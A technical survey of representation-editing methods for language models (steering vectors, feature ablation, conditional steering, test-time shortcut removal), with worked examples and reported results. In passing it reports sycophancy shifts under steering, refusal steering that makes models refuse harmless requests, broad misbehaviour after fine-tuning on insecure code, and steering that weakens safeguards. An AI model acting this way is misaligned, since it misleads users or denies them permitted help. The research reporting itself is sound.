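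### Three ways to edit a representation

Let h be the model's representation of the text at some layer. The three common edits are:

Adding a vector: h → h + αw

Projecting out a direction: h → h − (h·u)u

Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature: h → h − zⱼfⱼ

Here w is a steering vector, α is its strength and u, as before, has length 1. In the last formula, fⱼ is the feature's direction and zⱼ is its strength on the current text. One common kind of sparse autoencoder calculates the strengths and the rebuilt representation ĥ as

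z = TopK(Eh + b_E)

ĥ = Dz + b_D

where E and D are learned matrices, b_E and b_D are learned constants, and the columns of D are the feature directions. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. If the developer passes ĥ on to later layers instead of h, the model also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Subtracting zⱼfⱼ from h itself avoids that loss.

The earlier example with four comments assumed that the developer knew the exact direction for "mentions gay people". In practice, the developer has to estimate it from examples. Suppose 60% of the example comments that mention gay people are hostile, compared with 10% of the others. The difference between the two groups' means is then (1, 0.5), which includes some hostility even though the two true directions are perpendicular.

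The table shows how each edit uses this slanted direction. The last column assumes a sparse autoencoder feature that points in the same direction and is active only when a comment mentions gay people.

| Comment | Original | Subtracting the vector | Projecting out the direction | Switching off the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man" | (1, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, −0.5) |
| "I am a tall man" | (0, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
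| "I hate all gay people" | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| "I hate all cocktails" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

All three edits at least halve the hostility of "I hate all gay people", the second number in each pair. Switching off the feature is the only edit that leaves both comments that don't mention gay people unchanged. The developer could prevent the damage to hostility by choosing examples in which hostile comments are equally common in both groups, which would give the correct direction, (1, 0).

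### Overlapping directions

A perfectly estimated direction can still overlap with others. Researchers think that language models represent more features than they have activations, and that many directions cannot all meet at right angles. If an edit adds δ along the direction fⱼ, the reading along another direction fₖ changes by δ(fⱼ·fₖ). The squared changes to all the other readings add up to

δ² Σₖ≠ⱼ (fⱼ·fₖ)²

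Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove that, in a simplified linear model, the sum of the squared changes along other features limits how far the edited model's output can differ from that of an ideal, isolated edit. For d directions of length 1 in a space with m dimensions, an edit of size δ produces a sum that averages at least δ²(d/m − 1). Their autoencoder has 65,536 features and the model, Gemma 2 2B, has 2,304 activations per layer, so adding 1 along a feature produces squared changes along the others that total at least 27 on average.

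If the overlap were spread evenly, it would change each of the other readings by only about 0.02, which TopK would usually discard. The overlap causes problems when it is concentrated in a few related features.

Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by adding a penalty to the autoencoder's training, then fine-tuned the language model around the autoencoder. They found 12 features for male first names and, in 3,960 tests, swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the solutions, up from 62.2% without a penalty, and accuracy stayed about the same.

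The edited model can also adapt a new concept to the surrounding text. When a feature for aquariums replaced "Mike", the model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year.

The name is an irrelevant feature in these tests because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing it never changes the answer to the problem. The results therefore show that less overlap makes swaps more reliable, but not what happens when the edited feature is useful. Weaker penalties gave mixed results on two other measures of interference.

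### Predicting side effects before an edit

Later layers transform the representation, so an edit's effects also depend on how sensitive those layers are. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a first-order approximation. If φⱼ(h) is the strength of feature j at a later layer, then adding α times the direction d_f changes it by approximately

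α ∇φⱼ(h)·d_f

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) measures how feature j responds to small changes in the representation. It usually varies with the text, so the same edit can have different side effects in different contexts.

Duan tried to predict these side effects without making the edit. For 300 features in each of four models, he recorded properties such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours' and how strongly it affects the next word. He then steered with each feature and measured the edit's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the edit pushes the model's output in the same direction across texts, with a maximum of 1. Collateral is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

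He used some of the features to train a simple predictor, ranked the rest and tested the highest and lowest on new texts:

| Model | Stability, best-ranked | Stability, worst-ranked | Collateral, best-ranked | Collateral, worst-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

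Both differences were statistically significant only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, only stability differed significantly, and in Gemma and Llama, only collateral did. The best single predictor of collateral was crowding among directions in GPT-2 small, while in Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the next word. A developer would therefore have to fit a new predictor for each model.

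The Llama result is still useful, because the best-ranked features caused about a quarter less collateral change for the same effect on the output. But the measure counts every change in a later feature as collateral, including changes that should happen. For example, if an edit makes a model write about Paris, features related to France should become more active.

### Weighting the damage

If all directions mattered equally, the least damaging edit would be the smallest one that achieved the desired effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, drop that assumption. Let x be the representation after the edit, and let f be the direction of some other feature. The change in the reading along f is f·(x − h), and its expected square over all such features is

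E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ]

Their method, COAST, looks for the x that minimises this quantity under two conditions:

‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

They first rescale h to length 1 and restore its original length after the edit. The target direction d also has length 1, so α is now the cosine of the angle between the edited representation and d. The conditions fix the amount of steering, but many points achieve that amount, and the method determines which one is used.

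Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Σ has to come from somewhere else. A sparse autoencoder could supply approximate directions, with more weight on those that are often or strongly active. But a simple weighted sum over those directions ignores features that tend to be active together. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second-moment matrix of the activations on a reference text:

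Σ = E[h hᵀ]

For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the average squared reading along v. An edit therefore has large side effects if it moves the representation along directions that are strongly active in the reference text, and small ones if those directions are barely active.

The choice of reference text then determines what counts as damage. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, and the edit has to raise their sum by 1. In programming text the mean square of the first coordinate is 9 and that of the second is 1, while in fiction it is the other way round. Leaving out the condition on length, the damage is:

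| Change to the two coordinates | Damage measured on programming text | Damage measured on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the smallest edit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.1, 0.9), best for programming text | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| (0.9, 0.1), best for fiction | 7.3 | 0.9 |

A developer who used programming text as the reference would choose the edit (0.1, 0.9), which would cut the measured damage by almost two thirds but nearly triple the damage to fiction.

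Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 tokens of general web text for each edited location, and they note that developers can choose a different text to reflect their priorities. This choice matters especially for a shortcut. If the reference text seldom mentions gay people, the method will put little weight on preserving the directions that represent such mentions, even if the model will run on a support forum where those mentions are common. The method also weights directions by how active they are, not by how useful they are for finding the right answer.

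COAST was tested on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six short benchmarks of general ability. At the same level of steering success, it was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector. Most of that advantage probably comes from rotating the representation instead of lengthening it, because a plain rotation that ignores Σ did almost as well. COAST's average accuracy ranged from 0.25 points below the plain rotation's to 0.33 points above it. Accuracy on school mathematics improved in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but each benchmark had only 100 questions.

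The small difference doesn't refute the theory. A plain rotation is the exact solution when features are spread evenly in all directions, so it may be close to optimal in these models. The experiments also used only one optimisation step per edit, to save time.

As further support, Nguyen and colleagues report that in one model, their measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. However, they varied the damage by changing the steering strength, and anything else that grows with strength would probably correlate with accuracy too. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the weighting itself is right.

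### Changes in other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on behaviour directly. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, targeting one behaviour at a time, such as social bias or hallucination. They compared five methods and tested the models on 17 datasets, which covered topics from scientific reasoning to flattery. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

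√( (1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)² )

where the sum runs over the n datasets that don't belong to the targeted behaviour. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Improvements count as side effects too.

Reasoning changed the least, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with the user or prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgments. Entanglement for the most affected behaviours was above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. A developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed most of these changes.

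Some of these side effects must come from the particular edit, because another edit with the same target had different ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods raised accuracy on factual questions by about 50% relative to the original model, but one made the model less likely to contradict a text it had been given and the other made it more likely. Reducing hallucination also moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B. Greater accuracy does not seem to require either shift.

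Siu and colleagues normally discarded candidate directions that greatly changed the model's output on neutral instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled, but steering was more effective for some targets.

Fine-tuning may make edits less precise. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the representation less even, which entangles unrelated behaviours. If they are right, tests on pretrained models will understate the side effects in the models people use, nearly all of which have been fine-tuned.

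*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly attributes side effects to small subspaces that several behaviours share. If so, estimating one direction more carefully would not be enough to isolate the behaviour.

Some side effects of steering may follow from the intended change itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model's stories toward social events reduced two other kinds of event, labelled "internal" and "world-state", by 7.0 and 9.8 percentage points. Doubling the steering strength increased these reductions to 16.1 and 24.5 points. If each event can have only one label, increasing the share of social events lowers the combined share of the others, so even a perfect edit would have this effect.

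### When the suppressed feature was right

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity that an edit should have. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays the same in ordinary conditions, and robust specificity means that it also stays the same when the inputs change.

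One experiment steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own memory, which is useful when the passage contains newer information. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship may remember that Arkansas did. If the passage names Duke as the 1994 winner, the desired answer is Duke. But if the passage only mentions that Kentucky won in 1996, it is a distractor, and the model should answer Arkansas from memory.

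These are the accuracies before and after steering with a difference in means:

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The edit had the intended effect on its target and did little harm when there was no passage, but accuracy fell sharply when there was a distracting passage. The other four steering methods showed the same pattern. With a distracting passage, steering lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points across all methods and models.

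In this experiment, the model's memory is a context-dependent feature that misleads it when the passage is newer and helps it when the passage is irrelevant. Steering reduces the model's reliance on memory in both cases. By the L/(L + G) formula, the edits in the table improve overall accuracy only if the share of contradicting passages among these two cases exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 46% to 64% depending on the model.

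Refining the steering vector's direction did not prevent the loss. Goyal and Daumé had already tried to protect the models' memory by adding questions without a passage to the examples that defined the vector. One method also removed the part of the target direction that overlapped with the direction it was meant to protect, but it still lost 10 to 22 points with a distractor. The loss persists because a fixed vector increases the model's reliance on the passage whether or not the passage is relevant. None of these methods was trained on distractors, so a method that was might find a better edit.

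Other damage in the same experiment came from the particular edit used and was clearly avoidable. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that learns the steering vector by maximising the probability of the desired answers gained 22 points on contradicting passages but cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 55% to 28%. Another method made the same gain and lost only 2 points on MMLU.

Goyal and Daumé also found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that standard tests miss.

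### Hallucination and newly taught facts

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme ran an experiment that helps separate the two kinds of loss. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rewritten as 20 different questions and answers. They then tested the model with a new question about each fact.

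They expected fine-tuning on new facts to make the model hallucinate more. To the model, a true fact it has never seen resembles an invented one, since neither has any support in its earlier training. Fine-tuning could therefore teach it the new facts, or a broader habit of stating things it has no basis for.

The researchers compared two remedies that use a steering vector for hallucination. Steering at inference subtracts the vector whenever the finished model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. The added vector already pushes the model toward unsupported statements, so fine-tuning builds less of that tendency into the weights. The push disappears when the researchers stop adding the vector after fine-tuning.

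They adjusted the strength of each remedy until hallucination returned to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100:

| Condition | Strength of steering | Correct answers about new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Steering at inference | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering at inference caused a 56-point drop, while steering during training achieved the same reduction in hallucination with a 14-point drop. At least 42 points of the larger drop were therefore avoidable. The other 14 may be unavoidable, or a better method might recover some of them.

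The avoidable loss can occur even when the vector targets the right trait. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model may recall new facts partly through its greater willingness to state unsupported things. That willingness is then a valid feature for questions about the new facts, though harmful elsewhere, and subtracting it removes both effects. A model trained with preventative steering has to store the facts in some other way, so it loses less. Similarly, in the one-example regression, setting the shortcut to zero after training spoiled a prediction that a model trained without the shortcut got right.

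But steering at inference also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, which is unrelated to the new facts, so part of the 56-point loss was probably general damage from a strong edit at every layer. Preventative steering left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

The fellows also tested whether preventative steering does harm when the training data would not normally increase hallucination. They fine-tuned the model on correct medical answers and on text it had generated itself. With preventative steering, the hallucination and sycophancy scores dropped to about zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed. But MMLU does not measure whether the model had become too reluctant to answer ordinary questions. All these results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters.

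### Letting people choose the features

The edits so far used directions that an algorithm found from labelled examples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that relies on human judgment instead. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so nothing in the training data shows whether the task is about profession or gender.

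SHIFT identifies the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's decisions. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and switches off the features they judge irrelevant to the task. For example, they would switch off a feature for words such as "she" but keep one for hospital work. On biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, the edited classifier was much better at predicting profession and depended much less on gender. Training the classifier further after the edit improved it again.

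SHIFT has an advantage over a probe here because a person can read the features and distinguish gender from profession, provided that the autoencoder has separated them. When gender and profession always coincide in the training biographies, a probe trained on them could be detecting either one, and those biographies can't be used to determine which. If one feature responded to both "she" and hospital work, the person using SHIFT would have to keep the shortcut or lose useful evidence.

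Concept ablation fine-tuning applies the same idea during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, identify directions for unwanted concepts, then project them out of the representation while the model learns a new task. At the edited layer, the removed part can't affect the model's output, so the model has to fit the data with other concepts.

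The developer needs no new training data and no examples from the contexts where the shortcut fails. According to a summary of the work, the method can reduce reliance on a misleading cue even when the cue appears in all the fine-tuning data. By contrast, invariant risk minimization needs environments where the shortcut's strength differs.

Casademunt and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. When they projected out the directions associated with bad behaviour during fine-tuning, such responses fell to a tenth, and the model got no worse at writing insecure code. This is a favourable case for premise 4, since the edit changed how the model generalised without harming the trained skill, which probably didn't depend on the removed concepts.

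An earlier paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025), tested the approach on two tasks with misleading cues. On a gender bias task, the method eliminated the spurious correlation, and the model performed well on data where the correlation no longer held. The other task gave the model two multiple-choice questions at once, and the model had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in 10 of the 16 versions of this task.

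## Using a feature only where it holds

Erasure and steering remove a shortcut even from inputs where it would have helped. The case for this depends on premise 5, that the model cannot use the feature selectively. The coloured digits seem to support this premise only when images are considered one at a time, because a batch shows whether colour is reliable and a single image does not. Shape and colour match in 70% of images when colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, but in only 30% when colour agrees 10% of the time.

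Suppose a developer knows that one of these two settings applies and has 20 unlabelled images from it. The developer could guess the setting from whether shape and colour match in most of the images, and would be right about 97% of the time. A model that followed or reversed the colour based on that guess would be about 87% accurate, compared with 75% for the invariant rule and 90% if the setting were known. Premise 5 is therefore false in this case, and several methods try to use the same kind of evidence in harder cases.

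### Stable features as teachers

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces an algorithm called Stable Feature Boosting. During training, the developer learns a predictor that uses only stable features, for instance with IRM, and extracts the unstable features separately. In a new setting without labels, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The stable predictor assigns provisional labels to a batch of examples.
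2. A second classifier learns to predict those labels from the unstable features alone.
3. A correction allows for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. The algorithm combines the two predictions.

If U stands for the unstable features and Ŷ for the provisional label, the correction is

p(Y = 1 | U) = ( p(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1 ) / ( ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 )

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of true 0s and true 1s that get the right provisional label. The algorithm estimates both from the stable predictor's confidence, so that confidence has to be accurate. To combine the predictions, it adds the log-odds from the stable features to the log-odds from the unstable ones and subtracts the log-odds of the label before seeing either.

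Suppose red usually meant label 1 in training, but only 10% of red digits have label 1 in the new setting. A simplified version of the algorithm gives each digit the provisional label its shape indicates, which is right 75% of the time. Among red digits, 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% get the provisional label 1. The correction turns this into (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 10%, the true share of red digits with label 1.

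For a red digit whose shape indicates label 1, the shape gives odds of 3:1 for that label and the colour gives 1:9. The combined odds are 1:3, so the model predicts 0. The colour outweighs the shape, even though the model used shape to learn what colour indicates. Without the correction, the colour would give odds of only 3:7, and the model would predict 1.

In theory, even a stable predictor that barely beats guessing is a good enough teacher, but a weak one needs more unlabelled data.

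The guarantee requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among examples with the same label, an assumption similar to the one behind the equation for a shortcut's contribution λ(s). An example in the paper's appendix, which is easy to adapt to moderation, shows what happens when this condition fails. Suppose half of all comments contain an insult and half name a protected group, independently. Moderators on one site remove insults that name a group, while those on another remove only the insults that don't, perhaps because a separate team handles hate speech.

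On both sites, moderators remove half of the insulting comments and none of the others, so insults are a stable feature. The unlabelled comments also look the same on both sites. But naming a group raises the chance of removal from 0 to 50% on the first site and lowers it from 50% to 0 on the second. Stable Feature Boosting would estimate 25% on both sites, whether or not a comment names a group, and so treat group terms as uninformative. This is a serious limitation for language because the disputed words often matter only in combination with the rest of the text.

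The experiments used images and artificial data. On coloured digits with the colour reversed, ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy, IRM 69.7% and Stable Feature Boosting 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled data from the test domain. Where colour carried little information, accuracy stayed around 70%, so the adaptation did little harm. However, Eastwood and colleagues chose the settings for this experiment using labelled data from the test domain, as is common with the coloured digits.

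The method also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on an artificial task that violates the independence assumption. The researchers suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test setting. On tumour images from a new hospital, the method reached 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both ordinary training and IRM. Little improvement was possible there because discarding unstable features had not helped.

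### Choosing features from unlabelled data

Zuo and Wang select features using unlabelled data, without relearning how to use them. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, fits a separate predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data. It then summarises the inputs in each training environment, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations, and learns a rule that picks a predictor from the summary. The rule minimises the chosen predictors' average error over the training environments. In a new environment, the method needs only enough unlabelled inputs to compute the summary.

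In the earlier example, where the feature X carries information about a hidden cause C₁, extra noise makes X less useful but also increases its variance, which can be measured without labels. The learned rule can therefore drop X when its variance is too large relative to that of the visible cause.

The rule fails if a different change leaves the same trace. Suppose extra noise with variance 8 enters either the hidden cause or X itself, and the predictors are the ones fitted before the change:

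| Where the noise enters | Variance of X | Squared error without X | Squared error with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause C₁ | 11 | 10 | 3.5 |
| X itself | 11 | 2 | 3.5 |

The developer should keep X in the first case and drop it in the second, but the two cases have identical input distributions. Zuo and Wang show that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. A moderation system that tracked only the frequency of "gay" would have the same problem, since the word could become more common because a site has attracted either gay users or people who abuse them. The surrounding words might distinguish these two causes, but only if the system tracked them too.

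A plain contextual predictor uses the same summary more flexibly, taking it as an extra input that can change every feature's weight. Zuo and Wang found that the contextual predictor was often better. They predicted bike rentals in Washington from four weather measurements, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The contextual predictor had a mean squared error of 30.4, compared with 33.8 for feature selection and 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four measurements. It also did better in the basic version of their simulation, with an error of 1.81 against 2.11.

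Feature selection became more accurate than the contextual predictor when five or more irrelevant features were added, because the contextual predictor had to estimate how each one's weight varied. With eight, the contextual predictor's error was 3.02, against 2.15 for feature selection. Feature selection was also better when the shifts in training were much weaker than those in the test. In a study of incomes in American states that used a fixed summary of each state, the contextual predictor's error for Alaska was 24.1, against 0.89 for feature selection, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. When both methods learned their own summaries, their errors were nearly equal and only slightly lower than that of ordinary regression.

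Most of a language model's thousands of activations probably need no adjustment between settings. That favours the more restricted method, although nobody has tested it on language models in this work.

### Suppressing a feature only when a detector fires

A developer can also decide for each input whether to edit the model. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so removing the hurdle direction for every input makes zebras harder to recognise.

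Their method changes an image's activations a only if a condition holds:

a → a − v (v·(a − z)) if the condition holds, and a → a otherwise

Here v is the unit vector in the shortcut's direction, and z is the average activation over images without the shortcut. The edit therefore sets the activation's component along v to its average for those images. One possible condition for applying the edit is that the model has predicted a class associated with the shortcut, such as "horse". Another is that a linear classifier detects the shortcut in the activations. A human expert could also decide whether to apply it.

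Bareeva and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, where adhesive bandages, pen marks and light reflections correlate with particular diagnoses. They measured accuracy on clean images, and on images to which they had added an artificial reflection:

| Network | Clean, no edit | Clean, always edit | Clean, edit if detected | Reflection, no edit | Reflection, always edit | Reflection, edit if detected |
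|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 59.8% |

The detector prevented nearly all of the damage to clean images, but in VGG16 it kept only about a fifth of the gain that always editing gave on images with a reflection. The detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out data. It was trained on natural reflections, and the artificial ones may have looked different.

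A detector for the shortcut's presence does not test premise 5 directly. It prevents the edit on images that lack the shortcut, but still triggers it when the shortcut is present and points to the right answer. The class condition comes closer to testing the premise, because it keeps stripes as evidence for zebras while removing them as evidence for horses. A detector could identify exactly the inputs on which a shortcut misleads only if it had access to the right answers.

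### What detector errors cost

Let L and G be the loss and gain from removal, as in the break-even formula. Suppose the shortcut misleads in a share m of cases, and the detector triggers the edit in a share t of those and, by mistake, in a share f of the others. Compared with never editing, accuracy changes by

m·t·G − (1 − m)·f·L

The missed corrections forgo m(1 − t)G, and the needless edits cost (1 − m)fL. With the figures for the trained networks on coloured digits, L is 16.6 and G is 49.8. A detector that catches 90% of the misleading cases and wrongly fires in 10% of the others would give these results, in percentage points:

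| Share of misleading cases | Gain missed | Needless loss | Net effect with the detector | Net effect of always removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.7 | −15.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | +3.0 | −10.0 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.2 | +10.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.2 | +40.2 | +43.2 |

Never removing the colour is best when fewer than about 4% of cases are misleading, and always removing it is best above 75%. Using the detector is best in between, which is a wide range given that it makes mistakes 10% of the time.

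The formula assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to what each edit would gain or lose. In practice, the errors may be concentrated in the cases where an edit would gain or lose the most. For example, a detector that misses 10% of harmless comments about gay people might miss mostly those that use reclaimed slurs, and the toxicity classifier probably does worst on those too.

### Conditional steering

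*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) applies the same principle to language models. Steering a model towards refusal also makes it refuse harmless requests, and the paper's method, CAST, was designed to address this. The developer computes a condition vector from examples of the inputs to be steered. While the model runs, CAST compares the current activations with this vector and adds the steering vector only if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. The results depend heavily on the layer checked, the threshold, and which side of it triggers steering.

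*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a version of CAST to counter a shortcut in logic, the tendency of language models to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion is plausible. For example, "All apples are edible fruits" and "All apples are fruits" do not together imply that all edible fruits are fruits, but a model may call the argument valid because the conclusion is true. The dataset had about 16,000 arguments in which validity and plausibility varied separately.

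A fixed steering vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 78.3% to 85.1% and roughly halved the effect of plausibility. It did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B when they had no worked examples. Valid and invalid arguments needed steering in opposite directions to improve accuracy, so no single setting suited both.

Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. Their method finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, checks whether most of them are valid, and steers accordingly:

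h → h − ŷ·α·w

where w is the steering vector, α is its strength, and ŷ is +1 if most of the neighbours are valid and −1 if most are invalid. This improved accuracy by up to 15 points on models that had not responded to fixed steering.

But the model's task is to decide whether an argument is valid. The neighbours already provide an answer, and steering transfers it to the output. This is a useful way to extract information the model encodes but doesn't use. It isn't evidence that a model can detect when plausibility is a good guide to validity, and in this dataset it never is. A detector for whether a passage is relevant would be a better test, because it might prevent the losses that Goyal and Daumé found when a steered model relied on distracting passages.

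Newer methods also select which activations to edit. *GAPS* (Fereidouni and Sajjad, 2026) edits an activation only if it reliably distinguishes texts with the unwanted concept from texts without it, and only if its current value fits texts with the concept better than texts without it. Most of the improvement came from the second check.

A check of this kind must also balance missed edits against needless ones. Suppose an activation averages 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off halfway between the two averages misses 16% of the texts with the concept and needlessly edits 16% of those without it. If only 2% of texts contain the concept, about nine in ten edits are needless. Raising the cut-off to 2.95 minimises the total number of errors and eliminates nearly all the needless edits, but it misses 83% of the texts with the concept.

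### Learning the setting from the prompt

Language models adapt to context without any editing. In an example from *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), a model asked for a poem about gravitational fields writes a different one for a teenager than for a physics graduate. The paper proposes treating the environment as part of the context, so that the model learns to infer it. It also criticises invariance methods, including co-author Lopez-Paz's own IRM, for removing too much information.

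The training procedure, in-context risk minimization, repeatedly picks an environment at random and draws a sequence of examples from it. The model h predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs, without their labels, by minimising

Σⱼ loss( h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ )

Once the model is deployed, the earlier inputs are those it has already received from the new setting. For example, a moderation model trained this way could use a forum's recent comments when classifying the next one.

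Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal model behaves like an ordinary one trained on pooled data when it has no context. As the context grows, the model approaches the best predictor for the environment the context comes from, provided that environment appeared in training and the context reveals everything relevant about it. If the two colour settings were equally common, this would reduce the remaining uncertainty about a digit's label from 0.81 bits to 0.40.

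The guarantee for new environments is narrower. It assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution for each label. Every such environment has a mirror image in which the two labels' distributions are swapped but the unlabelled inputs are identical. The guarantee therefore covers only test environments that are closer to a training environment than to any mirror image of one. The model could not detect a change that reversed every feature's relationship to the label at once, but it can detect the colour reversal in the coloured digits because shape still relates to the label in the same way.

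Gupta and colleagues report significant improvements on distribution-shift benchmarks. Developers using a large language model can also describe the setting in the prompt, for instance by stating that the comments come from a support forum for gay teenagers. This needs no training, detector or access to activations. But context can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Llama 2 labelled nearly every high-overlap pair as entailed when given three examples from an ordinary dataset.

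### The case for removal at test time

Matton and colleagues defend removing the shortcut from every input, on the grounds that its link to the label may change arbitrarily after training. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, doesn't try to recognise the setting. An editor rewrites the input once for each possible value of the shortcut, such as "I think this solution is correct" and "I think this solution is incorrect". The model judges every version, and the method averages the results:

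f(x) = Σₛ wₛ · M(x with the shortcut set to s)

where M is the model's predicted probability and the weights wₛ add up to 1. The user's actual opinion no longer matters, because the method replaces it with every possible opinion.

The right weights provably reproduce the best invariant predictor. The right weight for a shortcut value s is how often texts with the same relevant content had that value in the training data. But the trained model and unlabelled test data are not generally enough to determine this frequency.

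A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there are only two opinions, and the model gives a solution a 95% chance of being correct with the favourable opinion and 21% with the unfavourable one. Two different training sets could have produced these numbers:

| Favourable opinions among correct solutions | Favourable opinions among incorrect solutions | Right weight for the favourable version | Best invariant prediction |
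|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.66 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.18 | 34% |

The model responds to the opinion the same way in both cases, but the content alone suggests a correct solution in one and an incorrect one in the other. Equal weights give 58% in both cases.

Equal weights, or any weights that are the same for every text, still rank solutions in the right order, so they achieve the best AUROC an invariant predictor can have. Only the probabilities are wrong. Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each edited text by the language model's own probability for it. These weights are correct if the model's probabilities match its training data and the edits are equally natural. Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses these weights if they pass three checks on unlabelled data, and equal weights otherwise.

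They tested it on the mathematics task described in the first section and on telling attorneys from paralegals, where gender was the shortcut. These are the average AUROCs over six models. In the matched test, the shortcut has the same link to the label as in the fine-tuning data:

| Task and model | Reversed, original | Reversed, shortcut removed | Matched, original | Matched, shortcut removed |
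|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, not fine-tuned | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
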